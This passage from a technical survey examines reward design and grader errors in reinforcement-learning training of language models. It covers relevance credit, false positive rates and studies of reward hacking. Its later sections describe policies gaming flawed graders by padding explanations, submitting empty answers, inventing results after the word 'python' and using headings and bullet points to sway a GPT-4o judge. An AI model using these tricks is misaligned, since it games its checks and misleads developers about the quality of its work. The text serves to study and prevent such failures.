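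These four answers come from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the full reward, and almost nothing changed. After they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision on biographies was 31.6% without the relevance term and 30.1% with it. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, precision was 47.1% without the term and 47.2% with it. In the second run, the judge preferred the policy's answer about a third of the time, so the relevance term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

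Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the untrained model and the methods that produce long answers. These drops are probably overestimates, because a human audit found that the filter also removed relevant claims. VeriScore also credits other kinds of padding. In one biography it counted bare song titles as supported claims, and in another it gave separate credit to near-identical statements that a woman was a community leader. SAFE, an earlier metric, includes a relevance check, but the VeriScore paper argues that such a check removes too many verifiable claims.

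The study is weaker evidence about what the relevance term does in full training. Amatya and colleagues trained each version once, for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and they trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with about 21 and 20 points in the original study. The average reward also stayed nearly flat during training. If a policy barely changes, removing one part of its reward is unlikely to make a visible difference. Amatya and colleagues say that a run with a tenth of the training budget does not test the method itself.

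Much of the filler was present before training. On biographies, filtering lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the model trained with the full reward. On Alpaca-Fact, the drops were 12.7 and 15.3 points, respectively. The short training run therefore did not clearly increase filler. After filtering, the trained model scored slightly higher on biographies (0.342 compared with 0.325) on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. This gain was statistically significant, but it did not hold when a different number of claims counted as full recall.

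The two studies are therefore compatible. The original ablation suggests that a relevance term can improve answers when training changes the policy substantially. The reproduction shows that irrelevant claims still raise the reward, and that a relevance term worth at most 0.1 can be too small to offset that gain.

### Giving credit only for relevant claims

Amatya and colleagues suggest studying rewards that credit a claim only if it is both supported and relevant. One version replaces F with the number of claims that pass both tests and keeps all claims in the total T. Another makes the same replacement but leaves irrelevant claims out of T. The table compares both versions with the original first term on made-up answers about Leon Wildes.

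| Answer | Original first term | Filler counted in the total | Filler left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is an immigration attorney | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same claim and 20 facts about immigration law | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 claims about his career, 8 of them supported | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A refusal with no claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes rank the answer about his career first. If filler stays in the total, the policy loses reward for adding it, but also for adding useful background that the judge labels irrelevant. If filler is left out, it neither raises nor lowers the score, so training does not discourage it. The detail term would also have to use the new count, or filler would still raise the reward. Neither version rewards an honest refusal, which needs its own term.

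A relevance label alone would not catch every kind of padding. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that a model can get a perfect score on a factual precision metric by repeating an obvious fact such as "Biden is a human" ten times. Such claims are about the right person, so a lenient judge could accept them as relevant. Their method for evaluation first gives each claim c the weight

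w(c) = relevance · (−log P(c | claims true of almost anyone))

The relevance judgment is 0 or 1. P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given general statements such as "this is a person". If P is 0.99, the weight is at most about 0.01. If P is 0.05, it is about 3. The method then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, and the metric checks only those claims. If one claim implies another, the method keeps only one of them. It also leaves out claims that follow from the general statements, so "Biden is a human" would add nothing to the score however often it appeared. Jiang and colleagues designed these weights for evaluation and did not train a policy with them.

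A fixed penalty per claim is simpler, but it works poorly against filler. In a later stage of training, Liu and Wang subtract a small constant for every claim to discourage large numbers of inaccurate claims. If a correct claim earned 1 point and every claim carried a 0.3-point penalty, adding a claim would raise the expected score whenever its chance of being correct was above 30%. A specific fact about Wildes with a 25% chance of being correct would lower the expected score, while a basic fact about immigration law would still raise it by almost 0.7.

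Claim-level labels also let developers change which words training reinforces. Ordinary GRPO reinforces the filler in any answer that scores above the group's average. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) proposes directing each reward to particular words. The method computes the response's token probabilities with and without the information behind each reward, then applies most of that reward's advantage to the tokens whose probabilities change most. A developer who has a label for each claim could apply a negative advantage directly to the filler. For example, Authored-Sentence Credit could add a relevance label to the tests each sentence must pass.

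The closest tested precedent is the relevance reward that Wu, Hu and colleagues applied to segments of answers based on supplied passages. Their annotators also put relevance first, checking part of an answer for factual errors only if it had no relevance problem. As described earlier, a heavier relevance weight made the answers shorter and less complete. This suggests that claim-level relevance credit needs to be paired with a reward for covering what the user asked.

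Li, Wang and colleagues measure coverage with a checklist. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims, keep those that Wikipedia supports, and filter out duplicates and unimportant facts. One part of the reward is then

R_recall = (checklist facts the answer states correctly) / (all checklist facts)

The checklist reward gives no credit for facts outside the list, even accurate ones. When it replaced the truthfulness score, the trained model's win rate over the base model was 95.0% on LongFact and 81.5% on Factory, but its precision was slightly lower than the base model's. Adding the truthfulness score raised precision and kept most of the improvement in win rate. The base model had no instruction tuning and was prompted with ten examples, so these win rates probably overstate how much the checklist contributed.

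The truthfulness score can restore some of the incentive for filler, because it averages over all claims and safe ones raise the average. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that scores only the claims outside the checklist and gives full credit if there are none. Filler then can't raise the score of an answer that stays on the checklist, but a policy that has already added a doubtful claim could still raise its score by adding safe ones.

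For questions about a supplied document, a developer could build the checklist from the document instead. The list for the revenue question would contain the lost customer and the strike, so accurate statements about the pension fund would earn no recall credit.

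## Measuring and calibrating grader errors before training

Every reward described so far relies on a grader that is sometimes wrong. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how often it errs by having people label a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the grader's. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of that comparison. Most answers from a capable model are good, so a grader that passes nearly everything can look accurate while giving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

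### The expected score

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that the grader passes, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good answers that it rejects. "Good" means fully supported for a faithfulness grader and on topic for a relevance grader. Suppose a share q of the policy's answers is good. Good answers pass with probability 1 − FNR and bad ones with probability FPR, so the average score from a pass-or-fail grader is

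q · (1 − FNR) + (1 − q) · FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · q

This is a straight line in q that starts at FPR, the average score of a policy with no good answers. Its slope, 1 − FPR − FNR, is the difference between the average scores of good and bad answers. Statisticians call this slope Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that passes good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one that passes bad answers more often than good ones.

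### The FACTS Grounding judge tests

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven grading prompts on each of three judges, comparing the judges' grades with human labels. They describe the test set as 402 answers, 87% grounded (fully supported by the document), but their error rates fit 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded answers. With those numbers, a judge that passed every answer would be right 84.7% of the time. The table shows some of the results, with slopes calculated from the error rates.

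| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Span-level | 77.8% | 21.0% | 22.4% | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implicit span-level | 83.5% | 45.2% | 11.3% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 85.2% | 88.7% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | JSON | 80.5% | 32.3% | 17.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 83.7% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | JSON | 87.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% | 0.38 |

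With the span-level prompt, Claude caught 49 of the 62 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 77 grounded ones. With the SimpleQA prompt, it caught only 7 ungrounded answers but wrongly rejected just 5 grounded ones. The SimpleQA prompt is more accurate because grounded answers outnumber ungrounded ones by more than five to one, but its average score rises less than a fifth as fast as the share of grounded answers increases. If training raised that share from 60% to 80%, the average score would rise by 0.11 under the span-level prompt and by 0.02 under the SimpleQA prompt. GPT-4o with the SimpleQA prompt would be useless as a reward despite its 83.7% accuracy, because it passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers.

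The proportion of passed answers that are grounded also depends on the class balance. In the test set, 86% of the answers that Claude passed with the SimpleQA prompt were grounded. On hard questions, where perhaps 30% of a policy's answers are grounded, the same error rates would mean that only 32% of passed answers were grounded. With the span-level prompt, it would be 61%.

Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for grounded and ungrounded answers. Macro-F1 rules out the most lenient prompts, but it depends on the class balance and isn't always highest for the prompt with the steepest slope. For Claude, the implicit span-level prompt had a higher macro-F1 than the span-level prompt but a shallower slope. A developer who needs a reward should compare slopes directly.

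### What GRPO's rescaling repairs

A shallow slope might seem harmless, because GRPO's normalization removes the constant FPR from the scores and enlarges small differences. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with random errors the expected gap between the advantages of a good and a bad answer is

(1 − FPR − FNR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. When half the answers are good, the gap is 2 for a perfect grader, 1.13 for Claude with the span-level prompt and 0.40 with the SimpleQA prompt. The span-level prompt's lead shrinks from a factor of almost 6 to a factor of less than 3.

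Rescaling cannot add information that the grader did not provide. If errors are independent and each group has four good and four bad answers, Claude with the SimpleQA prompt would pass all eight answers in 58% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. With the span-level prompt, all eight answers would get the same verdict in fewer than 1% of groups.

Normalization also amplifies the grader's mistakes as much as its correct verdicts. When all eight answers in a group are good, the grader still rejects at least one in 87% of groups with the span-level prompt, compared with 11% with the SimpleQA prompt. Every advantage in those groups is noise. A strict grader therefore adds more noise as the policy improves, because more groups contain only good answers.

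In the theory of Rad and colleagues, random errors only slow the policy's improvement as long as the slope is positive. At a slope of zero the policy stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. The result for positive slopes assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a fixed penalty of this kind, noise also lowers the success rate at which training settles. Sampling many more answers per prompt may not help much, since the loss of accuracy persisted when *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried this with two small models learning math from rewards with injected errors.

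### Thresholds and calibration

The error rates of a checker that outputs a probability depend on the threshold for a pass. As a made-up example, suppose people label 1,000 sentences, of which 850 are supported. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at the lower end of each range.

| Checker's probability | Supported | Unsupported | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
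| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 20 | 73.0% | 0.57 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 170 | 40 | 86.0% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 87.5% | 0.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 85.0% | 0 |

This checker is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often people agree with it. For example, 81% of the sentences it scores between 0.7 and 0.9 are supported. A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy but passes 95 of the 150 unsupported sentences. A threshold of 0.9 passes only 20 of them but rejects 250 supported ones.

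Any calibrated checker is most accurate at a threshold of 0.5, but its slope is highest when the threshold equals the share of good items in the labeled sample, here 0.85. That score occurs at the same rate among supported and unsupported sentences. Tuning the threshold for accuracy on mostly good answers therefore makes the grader too lenient for training.

Calibration also depends on the mix of answers. If only half of the policy's sentences were supported, a score of 0.85 from the same checker would mean a 50% chance of support. The developer needs to check calibration on answers like those the policy will write.

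A reward can also use the probability itself, as graded credit does above its threshold. The relevant measure is then the difference between the average scores of supported and unsupported sentences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case where a weak grader worked better with graded use. When a model trained on its own majority answers to math problems, a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% helped if it adjusted the weight of each vote, but hurt if it filtered votes out. However, differences in graded scores among supported sentences may reflect wording. If a checker gives copied text 0.99 and accurate paraphrases 0.90, graded credit rewards copying more than paraphrasing.

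### Newer judges

The first FACTS Grounding test used judges from 2024. For the benchmark's second version, published in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested newer judges on 320 labeled answers, about 79% of them grounded. They report precision and recall, which can be used to calculate the error rates.

| Judge | Prompt version | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 71.6% | 32% | 27% | 0.40 |
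| GPT-5 | 1 | 79.1% | 72% | 7% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 75.9% | 51% | 17% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 80.0% | 66% | 8% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 80.9% | 85% | 1% | 0.14 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest judge in the table, was the most accurate and had the shallowest slope. Changing the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5's slope and lowered its accuracy by more than 7 points. Cheng and colleagues selected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with the second prompt. These two had the steepest slopes of the 13 combinations tested, although a judge that passed everything would have been more accurate than either.

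The judges from the first benchmark did much worse on the new answers. With the version 1 prompts, the slope was 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 0.44, 0.51 and 0.38 for their selected prompts in the earlier test. Each false positive rate is based on fewer than 70 ungrounded answers, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points, which is too small to explain the drops. The new answers may contain subtler errors. A slope measured on one set of answers may not hold for another.

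Gupta and Joshi collect results from other tasks. In one study, a weak judge had an FPR of 10.3% and an FNR of 6.8% on medical rubrics, a slope of 0.83. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, a slope of 0.76. The study measured these errors against a panel of stronger models rather than people. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + slope) / 2, so their slopes ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. Likewise, the small MiniCheck model's balanced accuracy of 74.7% corresponds to a slope of 0.49.

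### A human audit of 300 claims

The FACTS judges mostly err by accepting too much. Amatya and colleagues found the opposite in VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, and in the language model they used to filter out irrelevant claims. Without seeing the automatic verdicts, two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims, sampled evenly from the four combinations of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant.

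Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance grader was right about 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed. The annotators agreed on 78% of the support labels and 84% of the relevance labels, so the accuracy figures describe the clearer cases.

The percentages are shares of each verdict that people confirmed, not error rates. To convert them, let a be the share of claims that the grader accepts, u the share of acceptances that people confirm and v the share of rejections that they confirm. Then

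FPR = a(1 − u) / (a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v)

FNR = (1 − a)(1 − v) / (au + (1 − a)(1 − v))

If the grader accepts half the claims, VeriScore's error rates are about 4% and 27%, and the relevance grader's are about 2% and 31%. Both slopes are close to 0.7, much steeper than those of the FACTS judges, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. These figures depend on a, the share of claims the grader accepts. If VeriScore accepted 80% of the claims and people confirmed the same shares, its error rates would be 16% and 8%.

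Many of VeriScore's wrong rejections probably come from missing evidence, since it labels a true claim unsupported when the search finds nothing to confirm it. Amatya and colleagues also checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article, and its passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

### What one-sided errors teach a policy

An over-strict grader that rejects good claims at random mainly slows learning. It does more harm when it rejects some kinds of good claims more often than others. Suppose it passes true but unusual details 50% of the time and equally true general statements 95% of the time. The policy can then raise its score by replacing details with general statements. Similarly, a relevance grader that often rejects useful background trains the policy to leave it out.

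*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of avoidance in arithmetic. The verifier wrongly rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually solved about as many problems as models trained with a perfect verifier. Leaving out specific details would harm the user in a way that leaving out a formatting mark does not.

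Combining strict graders makes the problem worse. The previous section described rewards that credit a claim only if it is both supported and relevant. If the two graders err independently at the rates above, a claim that deserves credit would pass both tests only about half the time.

An over-lenient faithfulness grader makes fabrication cheap. With Claude's SimpleQA prompt, an ungrounded answer scores on average only 0.10 less than a grounded one, so the policy gains by inventing a cause whenever that raises the rest of its reward by more than 0.10. In a weighted sum of two pass-or-fail scores, the effective weight of relevance compared with faithfulness is

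w · (slope of the relevance grader) / (slope of the faithfulness grader)

With slopes of 0.67 and 0.10, a nominal weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of almost 7. A developer should therefore measure both graders before choosing w.

At equal slopes, false positives seem to lower scores more than false negatives do. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments by Rad and colleagues in which a model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a slope of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

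### Choosing and combining judges

Selecting a prompt by its slope takes more labels than most tests have, especially of bad answers. El Mansouri and colleagues give a sufficient number of labels of each kind for estimating a slope J to within a relative error δ, with a probability of at least 1 − η:

m ≥ 2 · ln(4/η) / (δ² · J²)

For an error of 20% and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 680 good and 680 bad answers at a slope of 0.57, and about 22,600 of each at a slope of 0.10. The formula is conservative, but it shows that weak graders are the hardest to measure. A developer who tries many prompts on the same small sample will overestimate how well the best one performs, so the final error rates for that prompt should come from fresh labels.

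Bad answers are scarce when the policy is good, but they can be created artificially. El Mansouri and colleagues did this by changing numbers in correct math solutions. Such errors may be easier to spot than a policy's own, in which case the measured FPR is too low.

Averaging several judges can reduce noise because independent errors partly cancel. Jacovi and colleagues average three because models tend to favor their own outputs. The slope of the average is only the average of the slopes, which is 0.44 for their three selected combinations. If the judges' errors were independent, requiring all three to pass an answer would lower the FPR to 8% and raise the FNR to 30%, for a slope of 0.61.

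Real judges, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges were about as informative as two independent votes. Methods that account for these correlated errors helped in one study and did little in another, and neither study tested them in reinforcement learning.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a formula can remove the bias from a pass-or-fail score r:

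corrected score = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The correction removes the grader's bias, so scores average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, but it amplifies the noise of a weak grader. With Claude's span-level prompt, a pass becomes 1.40 and a rejection −0.37. With the SimpleQA prompt, a pass becomes 1.15 and a rejection −9.0, so wrongly rejecting a good answer lowers its score by about 10 points.

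In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because normalization cancels any constant shift or positive rescaling of the scores. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free scores would have, or use Dr. GRPO, which has no such divisor. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO divides every advantage by the same slope. This strengthens the reward relative to the drift penalty but doesn't change which answers the algorithm reinforces. Egashira and colleagues describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

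The correction still helped in experiments with two small models. With a math reward model that had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%, it raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. With a code grader that passed 53% of bad answers, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is good. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained on reference answers that were actually wrong, rather than on randomly flipped scores. Two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than plain GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, a correction also failed in that study, even when it used the true error rates. A checker that consistently accepts answers that misread a passage would violate the same assumption.

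### Checking subgroups and the trained policy

An average error rate can hide errors that occur mostly in one kind of answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that wrongly accept some faulty code and found the harmful mistakes concentrated on a few tasks that a check before training could identify. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. A developer could similarly measure a faithfulness grader's error rates separately for copied sentences, rewritten sentences, claims that combine several passages, and refusals.

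Error rates also change with the model that writes the answers and the difficulty of the problem. In another study in the survey, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but 17% of those from strong ones. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing model-based graders with deliberately deceptive answers. For the later measurement, people can label equal numbers of passed and rejected answers, and the conversion formulas above then give the error rates at the policy's actual pass rate. Measuring only at the start isn't enough, because errors can grow during training. Egashira and colleagues describe a run in which performance collapsed completely even though the verifier's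 initial false positive rate was very low.

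## What happens when a model trains against a flawed grader

A false positive rate measured before training applies only to the answers the policy writes at that point. Training makes the answers that the grader accepts more common, so the rate can rise even though the grader stays the same. Suppose a faithfulness judge passes every fabricated answer that begins "According to the report" and catches all other fabrications. If 2% of fabricated answers begin that way before training, the false positive rate is 2%, and it rises to 100% if the policy learns to begin every answer that way.

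Egashira and colleagues produced this effect in arithmetic. In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the correct number. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the policy had little to learn from. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar collapse with a language model as the judge. It happened in 5 of 10 runs on math problems, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

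### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two rates that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = (share of the policy's answers that show a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern)

In the experiments, the policy writes 256 answers per training step. A worthless pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes the grader 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one, so training reinforces it more slowly.

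One study planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct, in the supervised tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It then trained the model on math problems against seven judges, which compared the model's answers with reference answers. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

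A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the same fine-tuned judge. Fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but brought little improvement in reinforcement learning and led to signs of reward hacking.

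Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy usually got wrong, and GRPO's normalization helps explain this. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, as the lone refusal described earlier did, but if six pass, each gets only +0.58. A worthless answer that the judge wrongly passes is therefore reinforced most strongly when almost all the other answers in its group fail.

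The planted answers limit what these experiments show about ordinary training. Without planting, only 19 of about 175,000 answers showed any of the 14 patterns, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. Untrained models already produce copying and filler often, so these need no planting and a developer could measure exposure to them directly.

### Padding an explanation with extra reasons

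Most experiments can only estimate the true quality of an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks actions. The program uses ten features, such as the user's role, and has only 124,416 possible inputs, so it is possible to compute exactly which features determined each decision. The true score of an explanation combines precision and recall, so it penalizes irrelevant features as well as missing ones.

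One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Training against it raised the grader's score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one case it cited eight features where three were enough. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average. A grader that rewarded only recall also caused padding, and its score ended at 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. The basic citation reward described earlier has the same flaw.

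Before training began, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict what kind of failure a grader would cause. They based the prediction on how often the grader preferred the worse of two explanations, whether it scored too high or too low, and how quickly its scores reached the maximum. They could not reliably predict how much harm would result.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied the same problem with open-ended questions, where no exact score exists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the answer's weighted score on a rubric written for that prompt. They trained the model twice in each field, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same.

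A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers for evaluation only. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on about 92% in both fields. The weak grader wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong grader.

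To follow the errors during training, they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader accepts the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and 0 otherwise. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects six of them, the rate is 60%. Criteria that only one or two panel judges reject do not count as rejected, so the measure is conservative.

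| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was undeserved. This share, the exploitation rate, may have risen partly because the model stopped improving, since the rate increases when correct new credits become rarer. But the answers also got worse on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, it reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

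The strong grader's rate of 15% to 28% is harder to interpret. This grader agreed with labels from medical and science experts about as well as the individual panel judges did, so some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes.

### How the graders were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the requirement the grader had failed to enforce. The examples in the table are made up and use the earlier question about a fall in revenue.

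| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32.9% | Names the lost customer and the strike | Names only the customer |
| The answer is merely on topic | 21.1% | States that a strike cut production | "Labor relations can affect a manufacturer's output." |
| The grader infers an unstated claim | 17.9% | States that losing the customer reduced revenue | "A large customer left during the year." |
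| A required explanation is missing | 16.6% | Explains how the strike reduced revenue | "There was a strike at one plant." |
| The answer substitutes a related idea | About 8% | Names the strike | "One plant closed for maintenance." |
| The answer has too few items | About 3% | Gives three sales figures | Gives two |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both graders' errors were split across the categories in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. GPT-5.4, a panel member, wrote the descriptions on which the categories are based, so the breakdown depends partly on its judgment.

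For a relevance reward, the grader error that matters most is giving credit for merely being on topic. If a grader accepts general remarks about labor relations as an explanation of the strike, the policy can earn the reward with filler that is easy to support. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would address the most common grader error, but not this one.

### When the rubric is the problem

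Training with the strong grader did not make the medical model's answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The judges' average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed.

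| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

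How strongly the judges preferred the untrained model also depended on their prompt. Judges without the rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction is reasonable, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. With HealthBench's prompts and more balanced rubrics, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and its relevance by 0.27.

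### Headings and bullet points that swayed a judge

An answer's appearance can fool a judge even when the judge has the correct answer to compare it with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident during a series of 16 training runs. Qwen3-4B trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, which was not part of its training, jumped from about 5% to 95%.

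On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training (8.0%). GPT-4o graded consistently. Over five repeated gradings, it marked an average of 33.1% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is lower than the 95%.

The model had learned to use headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labeled "Key context". To test whether this formatting influenced the judge, Su had another model add structure to existing answers without changing their content, and GPT-4o then graded them again. The table shows the percentage GPT-4o marked correct.

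| Model and questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Formatting raised the untrained model's score in every case. The trained model gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost points in its other three comparisons, probably because its answers already had a style that suited the judge. A weakness of the test is that the rewriting model might also correct wrong answers, which could explain some of the gains, including the larger ones with GPT-5.

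SimpleQA contained new questions, but the same judge graded them, so the evaluation repeated the training reward's mistake. The simple text search for the reference answer revealed the mistake. For long answers based on a document, a developer could search for a few facts that a good answer must contain.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the large model to score the results.

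Judges with and without reasoning scored similarly on a fixed test of agreement with the large model. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. The two types had very different effects in training. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high scores from that judge and falling scores from the large model. Bigger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor rubrics written by the large model solved the problem.

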